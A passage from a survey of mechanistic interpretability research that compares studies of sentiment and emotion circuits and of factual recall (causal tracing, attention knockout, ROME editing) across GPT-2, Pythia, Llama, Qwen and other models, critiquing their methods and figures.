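The direction therefore accounts for 60% of the circuit's effect if we count flipped answers and 73% if we use the logit difference. The average shift of 54.8% is barely past the 50% at which an answer flips. By either measure, more than a quarter of the effect comes from something else at those two words, which could be information about the particular adjective or a part of sentiment that the direction misses.

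Tigges and colleagues don't report the complementary test of disabling everything outside the circuit to see whether the nine heads could still do the task. They say they probably missed some of the circuitry, and they focused almost entirely on attention heads rather than MLPs.

The template also always puts "movie", the noun the review is about, just before "is", so a head could be reading it either because it is the topic or because it is the preceding token. Patching shows that the sentiment stored at this token matters, but not that the model would store it at the noun if the noun came somewhere else.

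A smaller experiment suggests that GPT-2 small uses different heads for other sentences. The researchers found MLP neurons whose output lies close to the sentiment direction, including one that responds to "hesitate" after a negation. They compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" and traced most of the difference in that neuron's input to heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11 and the MLP in layer 2. None of these heads is among the nine, which makes sense because the movie template contains no negation. The nine heads are better described as a circuit for reviews like those in the template than as GPT-2's sentiment circuit.

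### Two characters and a party

The second template, ToyMoodStory, requires the model to keep track of whose sentiment is whose. In a typical prompt, Carl hates parties and avoids them, while "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible". Both then receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The names and the character in the last sentence vary between prompts, but the two characters always have opposite attitudes. The measure is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous".

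In Pythia-2.8b, Tigges and colleagues found five heads with a large direct effect on the answer: 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to the repeated name or to "feels". At those two positions, heads 12.2, 12.17, 14.4 and 20.10 attend mostly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". The sentiment thus seems to travel from the phrase to its comma, then to the repeated name or "feels", and then to the answer. The researchers did not fully work out which heads write to the comma. In the 2023 preprint, they wrote that the later heads rely on the comma "partially", but they changed this to "primarily" in the published version.

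To measure how much information passes through punctuation, the researchers intervened on value vectors. For each earlier position, an attention head computes a weight, which determines how strongly it attends to that position, and a value vector, which is the content it copies from there. They froze these attention weights, so that the model couldn't respond to altered commas by attending to something else, and then swapped in value vectors from a prompt with the opposite preferences.

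Swapping only the values in the phrases before the commas, such as "Jack loves parties", reduced the logit difference by 38%, and swapping only those at the two commas and two periods reduced it by 37%. Swapping everything reduced it by 75%. In this prompt, punctuation carries about as much of the usable sentiment as the words that express it.

Patching the punctuation had more effect, relative to patching the phrases, when more text followed. In a further test, each preference was a short sentence, such as "John loves parties.", followed by irrelevant text about the character's hat. The researchers divided the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no irrelevant text, 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. They suggest that models may rely more on summaries in longer texts.

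The paper reports only the ratio, so we can't tell whether the periods gained influence or the phrases lost it. With no irrelevant text, the ratio is 37/38, or 0.97, for commas and periods together in the original template, and 0.29 in the shorter sentences. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the original prompt has more punctuation to patch, but they suggest that the share of sentiment passing through punctuation depends heavily on how the sentence is built.

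### Commas in real reviews

Tigges and colleagues tested whether summary positions exist only because the templates put a comma after every preference. They used Stanford Sentiment Treebank reviews with at least one comma, anywhere in the sentence. They again kept only the reviews Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, and replaced values with their averages over the dataset. The last column is calculated with the formula for above-chance accuracy.

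| What they ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | 71% | 76% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 18% | 36% |
| Whole vector, commas only | 81% | 17% | 38% |
| Random directions, all tokens | over 99% | under 1% | under 2% |

Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas does far more harm than ablating random directions at every token, even though commas are a small minority of the tokens in a review. Removing everything that distinguishes one comma from another (third row) does about as much harm as removing the sentiment direction alone, so sentiment appears to be almost the only information stored at commas that is useful for this task. This is good evidence that the direction learned from the movie template also describes the content of summaries in natural text.

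It is less clear how much of the sentiment passes through the commas. Tigges and colleagues compare the accuracy loss of 18 percentage points at commas with the loss of 38 points at all tokens and conclude that commas carry nearly half of the model's ability to use the direction. Measured by logit difference, the share is 18/71, or about a quarter. This seems the safer figure, because the accuracy comparison probably overstates the share. Accuracy levels off near 50%, and small disturbances can flip uncertain answers.

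The results show that the model uses sentiment stored at commas in real reviews, but not that it relies on commas more than on other words. Attention heads copy information forward, so every token after an emotional word can carry some of its sentiment. To show that commas are special, the researchers would have needed to ablate the direction at a similar number of other neutral tokens, such as "the" or "of", and find a smaller loss, but they don't report such a test.

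### Seven models on one template

The researchers repeated the value-vector experiment on ToyMoodStory in six more models. The last column shows the effect of patching punctuation divided by the effect of patching everything.

| Model | Everything | Phrases before commas | Commas and periods | Punctuation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
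| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

A value beyond −100% means the average preference switched to the other answer. Patching the punctuation has a substantial effect in every model, so summary positions are not peculiar to Pythia-2.8b. But the size of this effect relative to that of patching the phrases varies a lot. It is six times as large in Mistral-7b, but smaller in Gemma-2b.

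The two separate effects add up to the total only in Pythia-2.8b. In the other models, between a fifth and a half of the total appears only when the researchers patch everything. The two routes may interact, or the missing part may come from words that neither narrower patch covers, such as "and joins them whenever possible". The even split between words and punctuation is therefore a result about Pythia-2.8b alone, though all seven models show some summary at punctuation.

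None of these repetitions uses natural text. Tigges and colleagues report the comma test on real reviews only for Pythia-2.8b. They tested the noun summaries, at the second "movie" and the repeated name, only in templates. They also tested the attention heads they name, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b, only in templates. The ablations on reviews remove information at certain positions but don't identify which heads wrote or read it, so an entirely different set of heads could process sentiment in reviews. Tigges and colleagues say that patching more varied sentences would help separate the components that handle sentiment from those that handle a particular task.

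### Starting from descriptions that people wrote

A later paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025), started with more varied text. It used crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,800 short descriptions of real events, which crowd workers wrote when asked to recall something that made them feel a given emotion. One description labelled "pride" is "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", and one labelled "fear" is "A housemate came at me with a knife". The descriptions aren't strictly natural text, because they were written for a study, but they have no common sentence pattern or fixed word positions.

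But the prompt around the descriptions is fixed. It gives two solved examples, then the new description, then "Answer:", and the model must choose among 13 labels. Models matched the writer's own label in roughly 40% of cases or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and about 7% for chance. Tak and colleagues analysed only the correct answers, at least 2,700 per model. This filter can remove well over half of the descriptions, compared with 17% in the Treebank patching test. The descriptions that remain are probably those with the most obvious emotional cues.

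They studied ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. At the last token of the prompt, they copied the output of attention or MLP layers from the run on one description into the run on another, and counted a success if the model then gave the first description's emotion. This worked best in the middle layers in all ten models. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, attention mattered most in layers 9 to 11, and the MLPs in slightly later layers.

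For the comparison between models, they patched five consecutive layers at a time, which is almost a third of this small Llama model and makes the location somewhat imprecise. Disabling single layers located the effect more precisely, and accuracy dropped clearly when they disabled attention in layer 10. Removing attention in later layers made little difference, even at every token.

Two checks in Llama 3.2 1B make it less likely that the result depends on the prompt. The location stayed about the same across four prompt wordings and different numbers of solved examples. Changing the task to naming the first word of a description moved the important attention layers to the end of the model, so the middle layers are not where this model handles every question in this format.

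### How far the two accounts agree

The Llama results fit one half of the GPT-2 circuit quite well, since attention at the last token gathers emotional information from earlier words in both models. In Llama 3.2 1B, layer 9 is the first in which the last token attends strongly to emotionally important words in the description, much as heads 10.1 and 10.4 in GPT-2 small attend to the adjective and verb in the movie template. The depth matches only loosely, because the heads that read sentiment at the last token are in the last third of GPT-2 small, while the corresponding layers in Llama are just past the middle.

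The findings agree on a procedure and a rough location, but they can't be compared head by head because Tak and colleagues patched whole attention layers. Layers 9 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B contain 96 heads. The effect may come entirely from a handful of them, as in GPT-2, or be spread across most of them.

The summaries, the other half of the circuit, are harder to compare. To check whether the last token of the description held especially important information, Tak and colleagues repeated their tests on the last five tokens of the prompt. Only the prompt's final token stood out. If a description ends with a period, its last token is where the ToyMoodStory results suggest a summary should be, so this counts slightly against a strong summary there. But the five tokens reach back only to the end of the description, so the test leaves out the commas inside the text, where Tigges and colleagues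 found their effect in real reviews.

A movie template misses distinctions between emotions that a richer set of labels can capture. Tak and colleagues learned directions for how people judge events, including how pleasant an event was and whether someone else was responsible. Adding the pleasantness direction at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B produced more answers of "joy" and "pride", and subtracting it produced more "sadness", "guilt" and "anger". Intervening on the direction for another person's responsibility moved answers between "anger" and "guilt". Both emotions are negative, so a single positive–negative axis can't separate them.

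These interventions had no useful effect in late layers and gave implausible results in early ones. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues could change the tone of GPT-2 small's continuations from the first layer. The results may differ because the tasks differed or because the researchers changed different tokens. An early change to the last token alone is unlikely to persist once the middle layers bring in emotion from the rest of the text.

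### Removing the emotion words

Crowd-written descriptions often name the emotion, as in "I was devastated", so a component that responds to them might detect only emotional vocabulary. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. He compared 80 crowd-enVENT texts containing emotion words with 96 short scenes he wrote to convey emotions only through events and behaviour. One describes a table set for two, with cold coffee, an untouched plate and a small urn. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three topics.

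Keeman trained linear classifiers on the models' internal vectors and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of a class above a random example from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. (The 12.5% he gives as chance for the eight emotions applies to accuracy, not AUROC.) Classifiers separated his emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in the first 9% to 38% of the layers. To check whether they had only learned to recognise vivid writing, he tried 24 detailed but neutral stories, and the classifier labelled none as emotional.

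Identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed was slightly harder. The score fell from 0.999 or higher on texts with emotion words to between 0.933 and 0.989 on texts without them. Classifiers trained on one kind of text and tested on the other scored between 0.81 and 0.96. The representation therefore responds to more than emotion words. However, there were few scenes, and no independent readers checked that they convey the intended emotions.

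The components changed more than the representation did. Keeman disabled one layer at a time and called a layer critical if accuracy fell by more than 20%. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, only one of the 16 attention layers was critical for texts with emotion words. For scenes without them, he lists 12 critical layers, though one passage says 13. Disabling attention in layer 9 cut accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on scenes without them. This supports the view that the middle layers are important in this small model, which is also the one Tak and colleagues examined most closely. It also suggests that a tracing made with obvious emotion words, such as the adjectives and verbs in the movie template, can miss much of what the model needs when the emotion is implicit.

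Larger models depended less on any one layer. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, Keeman found no critical attention layer for texts with emotion words and at most one for those without. Several layers in these models may perform the same function, so that disabling one does little damage. This finding may be consistent with the patching results from the same model families, because Tak and colleagues also had to patch several layers at once to change larger models' answers.

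His explanation of his own patching results is harder to accept. When he copied vectors from a text about one emotion into a scene about another, he counted a success in all 17 pairs. He concludes that the patch carries a general signal that something emotional is happening, not the identity of the emotion. But he defines a success as a shift towards the source text's emotion, so the results point to the opposite conclusion, that the patch did carry the emotion's identity.

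The two studies' attention results also conflict. Keeman found that the last position attends mainly to the start of the text, punctuation, and the labels in the solved examples, whether or not the description contains emotion words. Tak and colleagues saw attention to emotional words from layer 9 of the small Llama model. If models store summaries at punctuation, we would expect attention there, but heads also attend to punctuation for other reasons, and the prompt itself contains colons and periods. Keeman did not alter the values at punctuation, so his observation is at most a hint that models store summaries there.

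### Heads and neurons for particular emotions

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) also studies individual components, but its task is different: the model is prompted to express an emotion in its own text. The paper disables one attention head at a time and measures how far the last token's vector falls along the direction for that emotion. It then tests the heads that cause the largest falls by suppressing or strengthening them. This ranks heads by their effect on an internal direction, whereas path patching in GPT-2 ranked them by their effect on the answer, so a head could rank highly in the first test without contributing much to the answer. Expressing anger is also a different task from recognising it in a review, so a mismatch between the two sets of heads would not by itself contradict the GPT-2 circuit.

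Other researchers have looked for emotion in single MLP neurons, which the GPT-2 tracing mostly did not examine. According to *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026), Lee and colleagues (2025) found such neurons in Llama models, and their distribution changes with model size. Keeman notes that Lee and colleagues also considered whether some of these neurons respond to related words or grammatical patterns instead of emotion. Templates make this problem worse because they repeat the same grammar in every prompt.

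*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the search to models that take images as well as text. It describes earlier heads that handle particular groups of emotions and later heads that handle all of them. Disabling random heads to the same extent had a negligible effect on performance. This resembles the circuit in GPT-2 small, where some heads collect sentiment and later ones turn it into an answer, although many of the later heads in the vision-language models attend to regions of an image. The movie template distinguishes only good from bad, so a study that uses it could easily miss heads that specialise in one group of emotions.

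## Where facts are stored and how they are read out, from GPT-2 to Llama and Qwen

A model can find the sentiment of a review in the text it reads, but to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" it needs information stored in its weights. Tracings of fact recall therefore look for the components that supply that information and the route it takes to the prompt's last token. Most of this work builds on two papers about GPT-2 XL. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, concluded that MLPs in the middle layers supply facts about a subject at the last token of its name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described how the model then selects the attribute the prompt calls for.

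Both papers use CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits to a model's facts. Its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects but only about 34 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or the city of a company's headquarters. Each record has a prompt made from a template, two rewordings of that prompt, the true answer and a plausible false answer. The dataset varies the subject much more than the relation or the wording, and it is entirely in English.

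Both groups kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each pattern until it named the right answer, then cut the text just before that word, so some prompts include a few words written by the model. They sampled 1,000 of these prompts. Geva and colleagues used the same procedure and got 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

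### Causal tracing on one prompt

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) show a causal trace of a prompt about the Space Needle in GPT-J. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the input vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. They then repeat the noisy run, restoring the value from the clean run at one token and layer. Doing this for every token and layer maps where a clean value can bring "Seattle" back.

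On the 1,000 prompts of Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0%, and the noise reduced this to 8.5%. They report an average drop of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows the share of that drop they recovered at the places with the largest effects. The shares don't add up to 100% because each row is a separate experiment.

| What they restored | Where | Rise in probability | Share of the drop |
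|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream vector | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten layers of MLP output | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten layers of attention output | Last subject token | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Ten layers of attention output | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 points | 43% |

The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model has to produce its answer there. The effect at the last subject token was a new finding, and restoring MLP outputs at that token helped about four times as much as restoring attention outputs.

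Meng and colleagues then tested whether the early effect depends on MLPs. They restored the clean vector at the last subject token but kept that token's MLP outputs frozen at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such gap. The clean vector in the lowest layers apparently identifies the subject, and the MLPs above turn this into facts about it. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that attention in high layers then copies the result to the last token.

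These results are averages, and some prompts don't fit them. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". To predict where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mainly on "Madame". In another case, restoring MLPs within the name did little, and the prediction of piano appeared to come from the word "performing", so a correct answer does not always mean that the model recalled a fact.

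### Attention knockout on the same prompt

Causal tracing finds values that are sufficient to restore an answer. Attention knockout, the method of Geva and colleagues, tests whether the model needs a particular route between tokens. In the Space Needle prompt, the route from the name to the last token, "of", can be tested like this:

1. The researcher picks a block of consecutive layers. Geva and colleagues used nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.
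2. In these layers, the researcher sets every head's attention score from "of" to the tokens of the name to minus infinity. The attention weights become zero, so "of" can copy nothing from the name, although the words in between still can.
3. The researcher measures how far the probability of "Seattle" falls, then moves to the next block.

In both models, blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Together with further tests, this led Geva and colleagues to a three-step account:

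1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention at the last token uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

To check the enrichment, they converted the subject's vector at each layer into scores for the words in the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers lowered this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Causal tracing also found that MLPs contribute most at this token, but these results place more of that contribution in the lower layers.

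For the last step, they converted the output of each attention layer at the last token into vocabulary scores in the same way. They counted an extraction when the highest-scoring word was the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of prompts with at least one extraction.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention extracts the answer | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The same, with the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
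| The same, with everything but the subject blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| An MLP layer extracts the answer | 31.3% | 41.0% |

On average, the answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector before attention extracted it, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked item. But this account doesn't explain many of the prompts. Between a quarter and a third show no extraction by attention, and nearly as many still show extraction when the last token can't attend to the subject. In the latter case, the words in between may have passed on information about the subject, or the model may not need the subject to produce the answer.

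Some of the extracted answers also look like guesses. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone link a token of the subject to the answer. One frequently used head links "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". Such links would give the right nationality for many people even if the model had stored no facts about them.

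### Word order and the first token

Some CounterFact prompts put the relation before the subject, so Geva and colleagues could check whether their sequence of steps depends on word order. The last token read the subject in the same layers in either order. Blocking the relation did more damage when it came first, and the damage was spread over nearly all layers, which makes the separate early step for the relation harder to see in those prompts.

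They attribute the difference to a quirk of GPT models, which depend heavily on attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is. The quirk also inflates the main result. When they left attention to the first token intact, blocking the subject reduced the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The peaks for the relation and the subject remained in different layers, so this check supports the order of the steps more than the sizes of the effects.

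The vectors for words after the subject can contain information from its name, so blocking them might also cut off information about the subject. Another experiment by Geva and colleagues makes this less likely to be the main explanation. They replaced the vectors that attention reads with vectors from earlier layers. Using early vectors for the subject reduced extraction by up to half, while using them for the other words had a weaker effect. The other words' vectors seem to be usable soon after the first layer, before they could have collected much of what the MLPs add to the subject.

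### Noise, window size and the probability scale

Meng and colleagues repeated causal tracing on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers and 20 billion parameters. They reused the GPT-2 XL prompts but dropped those the larger models answered differently. MLPs at the last subject token again had a large effect. Attention in the first layers mattered more at that token than it did in GPT-2 XL. They tentatively suggested that a model with fewer layers might have to gather the parts of a name in one or two layers.

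Part of any such difference can come from the settings, such as the noise. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the input vectors. With noise only as large as the standard deviation, the answer's probability barely fell, so there was too little to restore. Other kinds of noise, including noise on the word after the subject, gave a similar map with smaller effects. The location in GPT-2 XL is therefore fairly robust, but effect sizes from two models are comparable only if the noise damaged both about equally. Settings differ even between studies of the same model. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report a noise level of 0.025, while Hase and colleagues report 0.094. If both are standard deviations, the second is almost four times as strong.

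The results also depend on window size, the number of layers restored or blocked at once. Restoring a single layer's MLP output had a negligible effect in GPT-2 XL, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time. Ten layers is a fifth of GPT-2 XL, but more than a third of GPT-J and most of a 16-layer Llama model. In knockout experiments, blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL changed almost nothing, so the step from the relation to the last token only shows up when the researcher blocks several layers.

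Probability gains in percentage points are also hard to compare between models. The 6.6 points that MLPs restored are 35% of the drop in GPT-2 XL, but they would be only 11% of the drop in a model whose probability fell by 60 points. Comparisons between models should therefore use the share restored, or logit differences.

Restoring one component or one block of layers at a time can also miss parts that work together. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, and found that the joint effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Testing every combination is impossible in a model with tens of thousands of components, so they gave each component a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal output with its output from a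 contrasting run. They adjusted all the weights together by gradient descent, with a penalty that favours a small set of components. They define a version of the method for facts, using the prompt "Steve Jobs was the founder of", but their results on pairs come from data on gender bias. These results are a reason to try joint tracing on facts, but they don't show that the GPT-2 XL map is wrong.

### Adding noise to the relation in Llama-2

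Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, ran causal tracing with noise added to the relation's tokens and the subject left intact, in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Restoring MLP and attention outputs raised the probability most at the last relation token. Averaged over layers, the increase there was 2.23 points in GPT-2 XL, 3.15 in GPT-J and 0.06 in Llama-2, compared with at most 0.06 points elsewhere in the two GPT models and 0.02 in Llama-2.

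The last relation token has the largest effect in all three models, and Liu and colleagues describe the trends as similar. But the effect in Llama-2 is 37 times smaller than in GPT-2 XL. Llama-2 may process the relation in a more distributed way, or the noise may have damaged its answers only slightly, leaving little to restore. Raw changes in probability cannot distinguish between these explanations.

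A larger problem is that the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt. Restoration had already worked there in the subject tracings, because the model has to produce its answer at that position. We should therefore expect a large effect there whatever the model does with the relation.

Liu and colleagues have other evidence for a more specific claim, that MLPs at this token collect possible answers to the relation, such as a range of languages. They listed 200 attributes for each relation and counted how many were among the top 50 words at the last token. In GPT-2 XL, the count rose until about layer 36 of 48, and blocking MLPs lowered it more than blocking attention did. This would extend the account of Geva and colleagues, in which the relation mainly determines what attention extracts. However, when the model is about to predict "French", the vector at the last token will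 probably also rank other languages highly, so the high count could be a side effect of the answer instead of a step towards it.

### Early attention in Qwen

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, testing 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. For each evaluation, they sampled 100 CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effect, as in the original tracing. In Qwen-2.5 models, restoring early attention also had a large effect, which was concentrated in the fourth layer in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

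Their second test suggests the opposite. They restored clean values but kept either attention or MLP outputs noisy in the layers where each had the most concentrated effect. The table shows how much of the restoration effect each change removed.

| Model | Attention kept noisy | MLPs kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
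| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the restoration depends mainly on MLPs in every model, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They therefore used a stronger intervention, setting the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early attention this way did substantial damage in most Qwen models.

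But this third test measures damage by the share of the model's 50 most likely next words that resemble words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, not by whether the model still gives the right answer. For the Space Needle, a list with "tower" and "Washington" could score well without "Seattle", so a lower score shows that the output is less related to the subject, not that a particular fact is gone.

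Early attention may help Qwen identify the subject while MLPs still supply the facts, which would explain all three results. Restoring attention's output would give the noisy model a clean copy of the name, and the MLPs could then supply the fact. Keeping the MLPs noisy would prevent this, and removing early attention would make it harder for the model to identify the subject. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects, and early attention still mattered in Qwen, so it isn't only joining the pieces of longer names. But a token can also attend to itself, so restoring attention's output could still help the model identify a single-token subject. On this interpretation, Qwen differs in which component identifies the subject but follows much the same procedure afterwards, though no experiment has tested this directly.

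The results also don't divide neatly by model family. GPT-2 Large showed an early attention effect under restoration, while LLaMA-3.2-3B showed none under restoration but a clear one when the researchers removed early attention. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further, so they aren't independent evidence. They mostly behaved like the models they came from, although the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version gave inconsistent results.

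The comparison counts against the earlier explanation based on the number of layers. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers and showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token, while Qwen-2.5-14B has 48, as many as GPT-2 XL, and did show one. Choe and colleagues also looked at MLP size, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these separates the Qwen models from the rest, so the cause remains unknown.

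### Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

Meng and colleagues tried to confirm their tracing by changing facts in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table. A vector k identifies the subject, and the product Wk is what the MLP recalls about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds a vector v that produces "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, then changes the matrix:

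new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. ROME uses the matrix C, which describes how vectors like k vary in Wikipedia text, to disturb other entries as little as possible. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

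Hase and colleagues checked whether this match holds for individual facts. For 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, they measured the causal tracing effect at each layer and edited the fact at each of nine layers. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, a stronger tracing effect at a layer should predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

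The last comparison somewhat exaggerates the point. ROME succeeded almost everywhere, with average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Results varied more in other experiments, which covered four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task that copies the conditions of causal tracing, in which the edit has to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with other window sizes.

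Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing show different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where the model's vectors carry a fact while it processes a prompt, and editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They put this hypothesis as follows: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some ..."

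This reply defends the tracing results but also weakens the evidence for them, because successful edits no longer confirm where a fact is stored. The same limit applies to the editing tests in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which used 2,000 CounterFact examples. The paper applied ROME layer by layer to Pythia-2.8b and to Mamba-2.8b, which has no attention layers. These tests show where each model can be edited, but similar results in two models wouldn't mean that they store facts in similar places.

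Edits can still reveal what information is available at a token. Liu and colleagues compared ROME, which edits at the last subject token, with their own method, which edits a later MLP at the last relation token and adds a constraint to protect other subjects. The columns show how often the edit carried over to reworded prompts, how often it left similar subjects unchanged, and how often it left other facts about the same subject unchanged.

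| Model | Edit at | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects | Other facts, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Subject | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | Subject | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | Relation | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | Subject | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | Relation | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model also generated text saying that he played for Shanghai Shenhua. The trade-off is much the same in all three models, even though the tracing effects were much smaller in Llama-2. Word order causes this trade-off because, when the subject comes first, an edit at the name applies regardless of what follows in the prompt.

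## Recalled facts, guesses and ordinary text mixed in the same results

Meng et al. and Geva et al. both traced the prompts that a model completed correctly, and treated a correct answer as a recalled fact. But a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has stored her birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2025), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases and traced each kind of prompt separately. They built a dataset called PRISM for each of GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, because one model may have memorised a fact that another guesses.

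### Three tests for a prompt

The researchers sort prompts by asking three questions:

1. Is the model completing a fact? The prompt has to give a subject and a relation, and the answer has to be of the right type, such as a place when the prompt asks for a birthplace.
2. Does the answer survive rewording? An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the prompt, and as unconfident if it appears for only one.
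3. Could a shortcut explain the answer? The answer may repeat part of the subject's name. It may also be among the model's top ten for "[name] is a common name in the following country:", or for a version of the prompt with "He" or "She" in place of the name. The researchers call these lexical overlap, name bias and prompt bias.

They also use the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019 to estimate whether the model has memorised a fact, with a score of 1,000 as the threshold. The table shows the four groups for GPT-2 XL.

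| Group | How the researchers chose the prompts | Example | Answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Popular subject, confident and correct answer, no shortcut found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" | Singapore | 1,322 |
| Heuristics | Invented subject, confident answer, one shortcut found | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" | Japan | 8,352 |
| Guesswork | Unpopular subject, unconfident answer | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" | Russia | 3,282 |
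| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentence cut off before a word that isn't a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in the" | singles | 1,000 |

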